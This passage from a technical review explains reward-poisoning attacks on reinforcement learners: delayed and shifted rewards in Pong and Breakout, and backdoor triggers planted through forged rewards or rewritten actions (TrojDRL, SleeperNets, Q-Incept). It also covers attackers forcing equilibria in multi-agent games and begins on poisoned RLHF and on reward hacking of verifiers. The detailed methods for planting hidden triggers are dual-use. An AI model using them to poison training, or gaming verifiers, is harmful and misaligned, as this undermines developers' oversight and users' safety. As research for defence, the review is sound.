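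Multiplying the size of the changes by their frequency gives a fairer measure of tampering. In Hopper, a change of 25 on 2% of the steps averages 0.5 per step, or about 13% of the range, and it was enough to ruin both learners. By this measure, Xu and Singh's attacker used 40% of the range in Hopper to teach a random policy and 105% to teach an expert one. This suggests that ruining an agent takes less tampering than teaching it a chosen policy, but the learners were different, and Xu and Singh set no limit on the total change in those runs.

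Sun and colleagues' limits cannot be converted as directly, because a root-mean-square cap lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few rewards. In the Swimmer comparison, the cap was 1, about eight times the task's per-step reward range, yet their attack lowered PPO's return by only 15%. The wireless attacker had no budget limit and could change every reward earned while the agent was doing well.

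### Wrong goals and plain failure

A low return can mean that the agent learned nothing or that it learned something else. In Mountain-Car, Xu and colleagues found that agents rarely chose the penalised actions after a few rounds of training, so they had learned the forged task well. Under evasion, however, an agent still pursues the original reward while avoiding certain actions. Under inducing, it copies a random policy, which serves no particular goal.

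Xu and Singh's distances are better evidence that an attacker can dictate what an agent does. But a short distance only shows that the agent imitates the target in the states it met during training, not whether it would still work towards some outcome from an unfamiliar state. The clearest cases of a competent agent with a different goal are still Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' Half-Cheetah, which learned to run backwards, and their Mountain-Car, which learned to climb the opposite hill. The wireless agent's data rate alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

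### The access these attackers had

In all of these studies, the researchers assumed the attacker had access to the rewards. Evasion and Xu and Singh's penalties both require the attacker to see the state and action at every step and change the reward before the learner receives it. Both papers by Xu's group on online learners justify this access by citing systems that get their rewards from human feedback, where a user could lie. But a lying user controls only their own feedback and may not see the agent's state. In the robot simulations, a program computes the reward from the robot's movement, without human feedback. The wireless paper mentions hijacked feedback links and misbehaving devices as ways to gain access, but tests neither.

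The simulated learners also accepted any number as a reward. The true reward is −1 on every step in Mountain-Car and 1 for every step the pole stays up in CartPole. A penalty of 2.5 in Mountain-Car and 5 in CartPole changes these rewards to −3.5 and −4, which the tasks never give, so anyone who looked at the log would notice them at once. If forged rewards had to be values that the task can produce, the attacker could not have changed any reward in either task.

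## Experiments: delayed and shifted rewards in Pong and Breakout

Checking the log for impossible values would not catch an attacker who changes only when each reward arrives. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested such an attacker on two Atari games. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle to return a ball. It gets a reward of 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and the game ends when one side has 21 points. In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and earns a reward for each brick. In both games, the true reward is 0 on most steps.

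### Two sets of rules for the attacker

Sarkar and colleagues consider a self-driving car that learns on a test track. The reward for keeping to a lane depends on camera and position data, so a program must compute it, and a scheduler decides when that program runs. An attacker who controls the scheduler can delay the reward. The researchers say that ROS 2, a software framework for robots, lets an intruder replace the scheduler with few security checks. They also assume that the attacker can read the learner's memory through side channels, such as processor cache timing, but cannot write to it. Their experiments used a program learning Atari games, not a car or robot, and simply gave the attacker this access.

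In the *reward delay* attack, the attacker keeps a store of recent rewards. At each step, the attacker adds the true reward to the store and picks one stored reward for the learner to record for its current state and action. The attacker can hold a reward for at most eight steps and must then discard it. Rewards can therefore arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all.

In the *reward shifting* attack, each reward has a secure time stamp, so the learner would notice any reward that arrived out of order. The attacker waits until the store holds eight rewards, discards the oldest few (about half at most) and passes on the rest in order. For example, if the store holds the rewards for steps 1 to 8 and the attacker discards the first three, the learner receives the rewards for steps 4 to 8 in the right order but credits them to the wrong moves.

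Both attacks discard some rewards as well as changing the timing of others. Discarding the −1 for a lost point has much the same effect as forging a 0 in its place, and an auditor who added up the rewards sent and received would see that some were missing.

### An attacker that learns alongside the agent

Each reward the attacker releases changes the learner's network and determines what is left in the store. The attacker therefore faces its own Markov decision process. The state consists of the learner's current Q-network, the latest move and the contents of the store, and the actions are the rewards the attacker could release. This description would be complete if the learner had no replay buffer, but the learner in the experiments had one, and the old experiences in it also affect the next update. Sarkar and colleagues trained a second deep Q-network to choose the attacker's actions while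 the learner was training.

The attacker then has a delayed-reward problem too. What it wants is a bad final policy, or a particular one, and it can measure that only when the learner's training is over. Sarkar and colleagues therefore gave it a stand-in reward at every step. For untargeted attacks, this was

$$-\sum_a \tilde\pi_{t+1}(s_t,a)\,Q_t(s_t,a).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the learner's current estimate for each action, and $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$ is the set of action probabilities computed from the estimates after the next update, with higher probabilities for higher estimates. For example, if the learner rates two actions at 1 and 0 and the update doesn't change these estimates, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the attacker gets −0.73. If the update instead lowers the first estimate to 0, the probabilities become equal and the attacker gets −0.5. The attacker therefore gains by making the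 learner less likely to choose the action it currently rates highest.

This stand-in uses the learner's own estimates rather than the game's score, so when those estimates are wrong, the attacker may earn reward for steering the learner away from a bad action. The attacker also can't calculate the learner's next update exactly, because the learner draws random experiences from its buffer, so the attacker estimates the update by applying only the latest rewards it has released.

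For targeted attacks, the stand-in is 1 if the update moves the learner's action probabilities closer to the target policy and −1 if it moves them further away. Sarkar and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that needs no training. The attacker releases the highest reward in the store if the learner rates a target action highest, and the lowest reward otherwise. In states where the attacker doesn't care about the action, it releases a reward at random. In Pong, an attacker using this rule could hold back the −1 for a lost point until the learner rates an unwanted action highest. But the rule depends on the learner's highest-rated action, and the learner may take a different one when it explores, so the reward may go to the wrong action.

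### Random delays did as much damage

The learner was a common variant of the deep Q-network. Sarkar and colleagues tested it after every training episode and compared the learned attack with two crude attacks, one that released a random reward from the store at each step and one that delayed every reward by exactly eight steps.

Without an attack, the agent learned both games well. Under the untargeted attacks, it scored nearly −21 in Pong and nearly 0 in Breakout, and the crude attacks did about as much damage as the learned one. A score of −21 means losing every point, so a stronger attack could hardly have lowered the Pong score further. The Pong results also don't show that the agent learned to lose, since random play loses nearly every point too.

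Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made the attack only slightly more harmful, which is unsurprising because scores were already close to the minimum with a maximum of 8. Shorter delays would have been more informative because they could have shown the delay at which learning starts to fail.

Eight steps is a very short time. *At Human Speed* (2018), a paper on Atari agents with slow reactions, uses steps of four video frames and equates five steps with 333 milliseconds, so eight steps last about half a second. Sarkar and colleagues used versions of the games that don't skip frames automatically, and they don't mention adding a skip. If their agent chose an action on every frame, eight steps lasted 0.13 seconds.

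The attacks also worked on agents that had already learned to play. Their scores fell quickly as training continued with mistimed rewards, and the crude attacks were again as effective as the learned one. An attacker who gains access late in training can therefore still undo what the agent has learned. The assumption that the attacker can read the learner's memory hardly matters for this kind of damage, because neither crude attack uses its contents. An overloaded computer that delivered every reward eight steps late would do the same harm.

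### Teaching the agent to stand still

For the targeted attacks, Sarkar and colleagues chose "do not move" as the target action in every state where a well-trained network would have moved, and they accepted any action elsewhere. They measured how often the agent stood still when it reached a targeted state.

The attacker's choices did matter here, since both the learned attack and the hand-written rule clearly beat the crude attacks in both games. The learned attack improved as training went on, while the crude attacks stayed near chance or became slightly less successful. Changing the maximum delay did not affect the success rate. This is a little surprising, since a larger store should more often contain a reward worth releasing, and Sarkar and colleagues don't explain it.

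The target was easy to teach, though, because an agent that never moves satisfies it perfectly. The attacker did not have to teach different actions for different states. Xu and Singh used random target policies, which are harder to teach, but their attacker could falsify the reward's value. It remains open whether an attacker could teach such a complicated policy by changing only the timing of rewards.

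### Why eight steps are enough

Pong already has a built-in delay longer than eight steps, because the ball has to cross the screen after the stroke that wins the point. An agent that receives its rewards on time still learns to play. Delays are much longer in some other Atari games. *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum* (2019) reports that an agent needs about 50 steps to get its first reward in Ice Hockey and 180 in Frostbite, and that such games are much harder to learn than games with frequent rewards, such as Breakout. But eight steps is short by comparison, so the length of the delay can't be the whole explanation.

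Slow learning may be part of it. *RUDDER* (2018) proves that the number of updates Q-learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the delay of the reward. Each time the agent repeats the route, the reward's effect reaches one move further back, and the learning rate shrinks it at every step. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, the first change to reach a move eight steps earlier is 0.5⁹ (about 0.002) times the reward. Given enough time, information about the reward still reaches the earlier moves.

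A more likely explanation for Pong is that the screen soon stops showing who won the point. This is an interpretation that Sarkar and colleagues did not test. When the reward arrives on time, the ball is disappearing past one paddle or the other, so the learner can associate the rewards of 1 and −1 with different screens and pass their values back to the moves that led to them. Eight steps later the ball is gone, and the screen looks much the same whoever won. The score is still visible, but the learner can't tell from a single screen showing 5–3 who scored last.

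The learner then has the same problem as in the example of two doors that open onto one room. If it wins one point in ten, the late reward for the empty screen averages −0.8, and winning and losing strokes look equally bad to it.

The explanation fits a fixed delay better than random shuffling, because shuffling will deliver some rewards within a step or two, while the ball's position may still show who won the point. It also fits Breakout badly. Eight steps after hitting a brick, the ball will often still be on its way back to the paddle, and an agent that misses the ball never reaches that state. Late rewards should therefore still favour returning the ball, as they do when each door has its own room, yet the scores in Breakout fell almost to 0.

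To test the explanation, one could delay every reward by eight steps and show the agent its last dozen screens instead of only the most recent ones. If the agent then learned Pong, missing information on the screen probably caused the earlier failure.

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) uses versions of Tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man that give the score only at the end of the game. It notes that this change leaves the optimisation problem the same but makes it harder for the learner. A fixed delay of eight steps also leaves a game's total reward nearly unchanged, since only the last few rewards can go missing. As with reward shaping, the best policy can be hard to learn even when changing the rewards doesn't alter it.

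### Time stamps that check only the order

The shifting attack kept the rewards in order but still harmed the agent, which scored about −20 in Pong and far below normal in Breakout. Trained agents again lost their skill, even when the attacker chose at random how many rewards to discard. Unlike in the first experiment, the learned attack did noticeably more damage than the random one, and the difference grew over training. The targeted version also outperformed random shifting in both games.

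Random shifting probably does more damage by attaching rewards to the wrong moves than by losing some of them. If each reward had the same chance of going missing and the rest stayed in place, every average reward would shrink by the same factor, and the best policy would not change. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, which would take a third condition in which the attacker discards rewards without moving the others.

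Sarkar and colleagues conclude that this minimal safeguard is not enough, and suggest hardware that keeps states and rewards synchronised, or learning methods that depend less on synchrony. But the safeguard only checks that each time stamp is later than the previous one, although the stamp also identifies the step that earned the reward. A learner could use the stamp to credit each late reward to the right move, as under a matched delay, and skip any step whose reward never arrives.

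This would not stop every attack either, since an attacker who discarded only the −1s would leave the learner with no experience of losing a point. But it would remove the misplacement that made even random shifting so harmful. The failure Sarkar and colleagues found therefore comes from not checking the order, and their experiments do not show that time stamps are useless.

### Delay without an attacker

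No later study appears to have repeated the attack or tried it on another kind of learner. Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey found that most attacks on deep reinforcement learning change what the agent observes, and relatively few target its rewards or actions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives an overview of earlier attacks but has no category for those that change only the timing. Sarkar and colleagues' evidence comes from two games and one family of algorithms, and they report it mainly as curves, with few exact figures.

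The closest test of matching late rewards to their moves is in a study of ordinary delay, *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026). Two agents on a grid had to occupy their own targets at the same time. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching both targets gave 10 and ended the episode. The agents learned with Q-tables, and both their observations and their rewards arrived a fixed number of steps late.

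Sintes and colleagues compared three ways of handling late rewards. When the learner credited each reward to the current step and ignored any that arrived after the episode ended, it learned very badly, partly because it never received the reward of 10 for reaching the targets. When it also collected the leftover rewards, it received the 10 but still credited rewards to the wrong moves. When it held each move until the matching reward arrived, and also collected the leftovers, it performed as well as a learner with no reward delay. The only extra requirement was memory for the waiting moves.

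The delay was the same in all three cases, so this experiment shows more directly than a comparison between papers that misplacing rewards does harm. However, it used tabular learners and a constant delay, and no attacker was trying to defeat the method. Sintes and colleagues warn that waiting causes a problem for learners that evaluate the policy they are currently following, because the saved moves come from an older policy. They expect this problem to be minor for tabular learners but serious for neural networks.

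*Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov, 2023) studied this problem with PPO on simulated robots. The learner received its records of play with a matched delay. PPO weights each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy, which chose it. When the learner ignored the delay and used its current policy in place of the old one, it did not converge, and its performance swung between high and low. A matched delay can therefore also prevent convergence when the algorithm treats old data as current.

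Dividing by the action's probability under the policy that produced the record is correct but can make the weights very large. If that policy gave an action a probability of 0.01 and the current policy gives it 0.5, the weight starts at 50. PPO caps such a weight if the action turned out well, but not if it turned out badly. Lancewicki and colleagues instead divide by the larger of the two probabilities, so the weight starts at 1.

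In Swimmer, a delay of 10,000 steps made no significant difference over a run of 5 million steps, but performance fell as the delay grew towards 100,000. At 100,000 steps, the adapted version beat the version with large weights in at least four of eight tasks and roughly equalled it in the others, apart from one very noisy task. These results are averages over five runs. PPO coped with a matched delay more than a thousand times as long as the misplaced delay that stopped the deep Q-networks from learning Pong, though the tasks and learners differed.

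Delay had a similar effect in a database experiment. The learner in *Opportunistic View Materialization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) decides which query results a database should keep for reuse. In a run of 1,000 queries, it received complete experiences up to 500 queries late. Delays below 200 queries had little effect, but a delay of 500 drastically changed its performance because half the experiences arrived too late to use.

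Sintes and colleagues show that delayed actions cause the same error in Q-learning. If an action takes effect several steps after the agent chooses it, a learner that does not allow for the delay will credit the choice with a reward that an earlier action earned. *At Human Speed* delayed actions by up to five steps in six Atari games. Final scores fell significantly in five of them, and results in Ms. Pacman were mixed. But these agents could see which actions were still pending, and slow reactions make the games harder for any player, so much of the loss may not be due to misplaced credit.

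*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) compares agents that ignore such a delay with agents that account for it. Ignoring a delay of five steps was catastrophic in a physical control task. A version of Q-learning that accounts for the delay did best in 39 of 42 experiments. In a noisy version of Acrobot, it did better with a delay of 25 steps than the other methods with a delay of two.

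## Experiments: hidden triggers and hostile players

An agent trained on forged or mistimed rewards usually plays badly or strangely, and anyone watching will notice. An attacker can avoid detection by making the agent misbehave only when a trigger appears. The agent then passes ordinary tests, and the attacker decides when it fails. Security researchers call this a *backdoor* attack.

### Two behaviours in one policy

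In an invented version of the five-cell game, the agent can also see a lamp that is normally off. Each state now includes both the cell and whether the lamp is on, so the agent's table has separate entries for "A, lamp off" and "A, lamp on". During training, the attacker occasionally switches the lamp on and, while it is on, gives a reward of 1 for going left and −1 for going right. The agent learns to go left when the lamp is on, but still learns to walk to the goal when it is off, provided the forged rewards don't spread to the lamp-off entries.

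A neural network has no separate entries, but it can learn the same split if the trigger appears when, and only when, the forged rewards apply.

With the lamp off, the agent walks from A to the goal and earns 0.458, as an unpoisoned agent would, so a test that never includes the trigger can't reveal its effect. The average score weights each situation by how often it occurs in the test. Even if the trigger appeared by accident in one of 10,000 episodes and the agent earned nothing in that episode, the average would fall by only 0.01%.

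In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues were among the first to plant triggers in deep reinforcement learning agents. They used six Atari games and an *actor-critic* learner, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good each state is. The learner makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than the second network's estimate. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. When the patch was present, the attacker set the reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

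The penalty matters as much as the reward. If every action earned 1 when the patch was present, the second network would assign high values to those states, and no action would do better than predicted.

Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%. With the patch on the screen, the agents chose the target action 99 to 100% of the time. Without it, they scored about as well as honestly trained agents. In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many steps an agent lasted before losing a life:

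| Training | Steps survived with the patch | Steps survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 723 | 613 |
| Attacker changes screens, rewards and actions | 24 | 660 |
| Attacker changes screens and rewards only | 26 | 621 |
| Attacker rewards random actions | 20 | 741 |

The differences in the last column mean little, because the standard deviations are between 364 and 549. In Breakout, about 20 steps pass between hits, so the poisoned agents missed the ball almost at once when the patch was showing. The attacker gained little from also changing the agent's actions. The last attack, which has no target action, rewards whatever random action the attacker picks, so the agent learns to act at random when it sees the patch. This attack was just as damaging but needed more poisoned steps.

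### Why fixed rewards carry no guarantee

TrojDRL always forges the same two rewards, +*c* and −*c*. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that this approach fails in some tasks, and gave two counterexamples.

The attack can fail when later rewards outweigh the forged one. Suppose the trigger appears at a fork where the attacker forges a reward of *c* for the target action and −*c* for the other. The target action ends the episode, while the other leads to a state that gives a reward of *c* on every later step. With γ = 0.9, the target action is worth *c* and the other is worth −*c* + 9*c* = 8*c*, so the agent ignores the trigger. The attacker could forge a larger reward, but any size fixed in advance will be too small for some task.

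In the other counterexample, the forged rewards make the agent's normal play worse. An agent that has learned to obey the trigger receives *c* every time it appears, so it has a reason to take longer and see more triggers. Suppose the reward for finishing is 1, γ is 0.99 and the trigger appears on 0.5% of steps. Each extra step then reduces the finish reward by about 1% and adds 0.005*c* in forged reward on average. If *c* is above 2, the slow route looks better, and the agent will take it even when no trigger is present.

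SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose, removes both problems by adjusting the forged reward to the state. When the agent takes action *a* in a state with the trigger and lands in *s′*, the attacker sets the reward to

$$\mathbb{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and *V*(*s′*) is the return the agent can expect from *s′* onwards. The learner adds γ*V*(*s′*) back when it works out what the action was worth. The future cancels, leaving a value of 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else, however good or bad the consequences.

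The attacker also corrects the reward for the move before the trigger appeared. Suppose that move leads to a state worth 5, but the trigger makes the state seem worth only 1. At γ = 0.9, the attacker adds 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 3.6 to the earlier reward, so the move looks as good as it really is. The two changes cancel much as the potentials do in reward shaping.

The attack guarantees that, in states with the trigger, a policy is optimal in the forged task only if it always takes the target action. In all other states, a policy is optimal in the forged task exactly when it is optimal in the true one. A learner that finds an optimal policy for the forged task will therefore take the target action whenever the trigger is present and play optimally otherwise.

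Rathbun and colleagues assume for this proof that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows *V*. The guarantee also depends on the learner reaching an optimal policy. In the experiments, their attacker estimates *V* after an episode ends, using the rewards that followed each step.

The researchers attacked PPO in two Atari games and four other simulations, including a motorway where the agent must move left to let another car in, and a market where it trades bitcoin. "Success" in the table is the probability that the agent takes the target action when the researchers add the trigger to every step of an ordinary episode. "Return" is what the agent earns without the trigger, as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%. The version of TrojDRL they tested changes only states and rewards. All figures are averages over three runs.

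| Task | Steps poisoned | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: return | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |

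In Car Racing, using a fixed forged reward meant a trade-off between attack success and normal driving. With a smaller forged reward, TrojDRL kept 96.2% of the normal return, but the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time. Doubling the forged reward raised the success rate to 73% but ruined the agent's driving.

The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, because Rathbun and colleagues report each attack's best setting and tried six for SleeperNets but only two for TrojDRL. Still, the individual settings support the theory in Car Racing. SleeperNets succeeded 22 to 23% of the time when it did not subtract the value of future rewards from the forged reward, and 97 to 100% of the time when it subtracted the full value.

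The theory explains less of the result in Highway Merge. SleeperNets reached nearly 100% attack success without subtracting future value, using a forged reward half the size of the one that got TrojDRL to 57%. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to the attacker editing whole episodes after they end, when it can see how they turned out.

A success rate of 100% also doesn't show how much damage an attack does, because it only measures how often the agent takes the target action. The bitcoin trader's target action is to bet everything on a falling price, but the agent can reverse that bet the next day. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), poisoned agents typically fail only after at least 7 bad steps in a row in Atari games and 10 in MuJoCo, so an attacker who can show the trigger only briefly may achieve very little.

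### Keeping the rewards in range

Subtracting the value of future rewards can require very large false rewards. If a state leads to a reward of 1 on every step and γ is 0.99, the attacker has to subtract about 99. In Q*bert, where the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Many learners clip or rescale each reward before using it, which would erase such a forgery even if no one suspected an attack.

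Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore required every forged reward to stay within the range of the true ones. They prove that under this limit, no attack of the earlier kind can succeed in every task. In their example, the target action ends the episode, and the other action brings a reward of 1 on every later step. The other action is worth 9 at γ = 0.9, but the attacker can offer at most 1 for the target action. Some earlier attackers also forced the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this doesn't help because it doesn't raise the action's value.

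Their own attack, Q-Incept, falsifies the record of what the agent did. The attacker looks through a finished episode for moments when the agent acted well, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then trains on a record in which the agent saw the trigger, took the target action and did well. In the example, the target action now seems to lead to all the later rewards and is worth 1 + 9 = 10.

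This is close to a misplaced reward. The recorded consequences are real, but the learner credits them to an action the agent never took. The attacker needs more access than in most of the attacks described so far, because it has to rewrite recorded states and actions as well as rewards. With this access, Rathbun and colleagues can prove the same two guarantees as for SleeperNets while keeping rewards within their natural range. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the best action in each state. In practice, the attacker estimates the best action by training its own Q-network.

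The experiments compared the attacks on PPO in seven tasks, with all forged rewards kept within range. Results were averaged over five runs. CAGE-2 is a simulation of defending a computer network.

| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Normal score under Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 18,381 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% | 392 |
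| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 583 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 461 |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.5 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 14.9 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 |

Agents under Q-Incept also had a higher normal score than agents under either of the other attacks in five of the seven tasks. Pacman was one of the exceptions. Q-Incept agents scored 583 there, compared with 666 for SleeperNets and 671 for TrojDRL, though scores in that game varied a lot between runs.

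With the size of rewards limited, SleeperNets' success rate in Highway Merge fell from 100% to 1.5%, even with twenty times as many poisoned steps. Its earlier success had depended on forged rewards of up to 40, although a whole episode earns about 15. The limit is therefore a real obstacle to these two attacks, but much less so to an attacker who can rewrite actions. When Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without replacing any actions, its success rate stayed below 5%.

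The tasks differ because a bad action does more harm in some than in others. In Breakout, the agent can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, so the attacker has little loss to outweigh. In Frogger, one wrong move may end the game. In Highway Merge, a crash ends the episode, and the attacker cannot punish an agent for ignoring the trigger because all the rewards are positive. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might make tasks harder to poison by building them this way.

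### Other routes to a trigger

*UNIDOOR* (2025) reports tests of 53 backdoors in 11 tasks with three learning algorithms. A larger forged reward made agents respond to the trigger more reliably but perform worse on their normal task, as in Car Racing, so UNIDOOR's attacker adjusts the forged reward during training. When actions were continuous forces, the attacker had to change actions as well as rewards, because the agent rarely tried the target action and so rarely received the forged reward.

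In *CS-GBA* (2026), the attacker plants the trigger in a stored dataset. The attack targets three offline learners in Walker2d, Half-Cheetah and Hopper, and poisons 5% of the records, half as many as the earlier attack it is compared with. The forged reward is high but within the normal range, for instance at the 75th percentile of rewards in the dataset, so a check for impossible values would miss it.

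An attacker may not need access to the rewards to plant a trigger. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention untrusted simulators as a place where someone could tamper with the reward channel. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack called Daze, which plants a trigger through the simulator without reading or changing any reward. Daze matched TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept in tasks with discrete actions and outperformed them in tasks with continuous actions. Policies poisoned this way also behaved dangerously on real robots. Protecting the reward channel would therefore not keep triggers out if an attacker supplied the simulator.

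Real robots pose another problem for the attacker because they combine camera images with other readings. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a printed pattern stuck on a wall changes only the image. The agent may never have seen the pattern together with those other readings in training. The paper's attack uses printable patterns that vary, and it consistently outperformed earlier attacks on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

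TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all teach the agent to take one fixed action regardless of the situation, which is far simpler than pursuing a different goal. Rathbun and colleagues mention an attack on cooperating agents that comes closer to changing the goal, because it makes one agent head for a particular state.

### Forging an equilibrium

When several agents learn together, an attacker can also exploit how each responds to the others. A *Markov game* is a Markov decision process with more than one player. In each state, every player chooses an action, the chosen actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives its own reward. A player's best policy depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

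In this made-up example, two warehouse robots meet in a single state and act once. Each can try to lift a heavy crate, which takes both robots, or carry small boxes. The first number in each cell is Robot 1's reward and the second is Robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 carries boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Robot 1 carries boxes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lifting together is an equilibrium, because a robot that switched to carrying boxes would get 2 instead of 3. Both carrying boxes is also an equilibrium, because a robot that lifted alone would get 0 instead of 1. Robots that look for the better equilibrium will lift together.

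Now an attacker changes only Robot 2's reward for lifting together, from 3 to 1. Robot 2 then does better carrying boxes whatever Robot 1 does. It earns 2 instead of 1 if Robot 1 lifts, and 1 instead of 0 if Robot 1 carries boxes. Robot 1's rewards are unchanged, but it would now be lifting alone, so it carries boxes too. Both robots carrying boxes is the only equilibrium left, and each earns 1 instead of 3.

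Restoring the true rewards may not help. Suppose each robot keeps learning separately and picks its action at random on a tenth of its moves, so that it lifts 5% of the time. Lifting then earns an average of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, because the other robot is rarely lifting too, while carrying boxes earns 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05. The single agent at the wall eventually unlearned its mistake, but these robots keep carrying boxes even with accurate rewards, because carrying is the better choice for each robot while the other mostly carries.

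Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who edits the rewards in a stored dataset before several agents learn from it. In a game with many states, each state is a small game like the robots', except that the payoffs also include the value of the next state. The attacker has to make its chosen actions an equilibrium in every state.

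Wu and colleagues aim for a *dominant strategy equilibrium*, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium because each player's action is best whatever the others do. A rational player will follow it without having to predict the other players' actions. After the single change above, Robot 1 carries boxes only because it expects Robot 2 to do so. If the attacker also lowers Robot 1's reward for lifting together to 1, carrying boxes becomes the best choice for each robot whatever the other does. Wu and colleagues find the smallest total change to the rewards by linear programming, which standard software solves quickly. They show that attacking the agents together can require much less change than attacking each one separately.

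The attack also works on learners that allow for uncertainty in the data, but the attacker must change the rewards more. Suppose each reward estimated from the robots' data could be off by 0.25 in either direction. The difference between two rewards could then be off by 0.5, so to be sure that Robot 2 prefers boxes, the attacker must push its reward for lifting together below 1.5 rather than just below 2. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker again uses a linear program to find the changes, and makes the target the game's only equilibrium.

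### Steering a learner by playing with it

A hostile player can do some of this without changing any data. If the attacker controls Robot 2 and has it carry boxes throughout training, Robot 1 gets 0 whenever it lifts and 1 whenever it carries boxes. Robot 1 learns to carry boxes, even though every reward it received was accurate and on time.

In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) found that an attack of this kind is not always possible, and that determining whether one is possible is computationally hard. Suppose Robot 1 could also drive in circles, for a reward of −1 whatever Robot 2 does. Someone who forges rewards could teach it to do that, but Robot 2 cannot make it worthwhile. Robot 2's choice also sets the payoffs of all Robot 1's actions at once, while a forger can change each one separately.

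On the other hand, the attacker needs only a place in the game, not access to the learner's rewards, memory or training code. Mohammadi and colleagues consider this type of attack potentially more practical for that reason. With more than two agents, the computation would be even harder, because the attacker would have to work out how the others will respond to each other. But the attacker might also be able to exploit their conflicting aims and succeed with a smaller attack.

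An opponent can also exploit an agent that has finished learning, but the harm ends when the opponent leaves. Suppose Robot 1 always lifts and no longer learns. It earns nothing with a partner that carries boxes, but its policy stays the same, so it earns 3 again with the next partner that lifts. If Robot 1 instead learned to carry boxes from a hostile partner during training, it keeps carrying them with later partners. With a partner that is ready to lift, it now earns 2 instead of 3, and the partner gets nothing.

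BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player contests, combines a hidden trigger with a hostile player. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes the trigger as a sequence of moves by the opponent. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) calls this a *sequential* trigger, as opposed to an instant one such as a patch of pixels. A defender has to recognise a pattern spread over several steps, each of which may look like ordinary play. BackdooRL's attacker controls the whole training process and trains the agent to imitate a losing policy after those moves, so the attack doesn't depend on forged rewards. To a spectator, it looks as if a clever opponent has found a weakness. Replacing that opponent would end the losses only until the agent faced another who knew the moves.

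## Experiments: language models trained on false preferences or faulty checkers

The agent can also be a language model. Its state is the prompt, its action is the whole answer, and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. That reward comes from one of two sources.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a verifier checks each answer, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running a program against tests. The verifier typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

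An attacker could poison the reward by submitting false comparisons or tampering with the verifier. Most experiments on verifiers have no attacker, though. Researchers deliberately add errors to a verifier or study the errors it already makes, and a model that learns to exploit them is reward hacking. An attacker who planted the same errors should get the same result.

### Scoring each answer against the others

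Many developers train on verifier rewards with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives answer *i* a reward $r_i$. The learner then computes the answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

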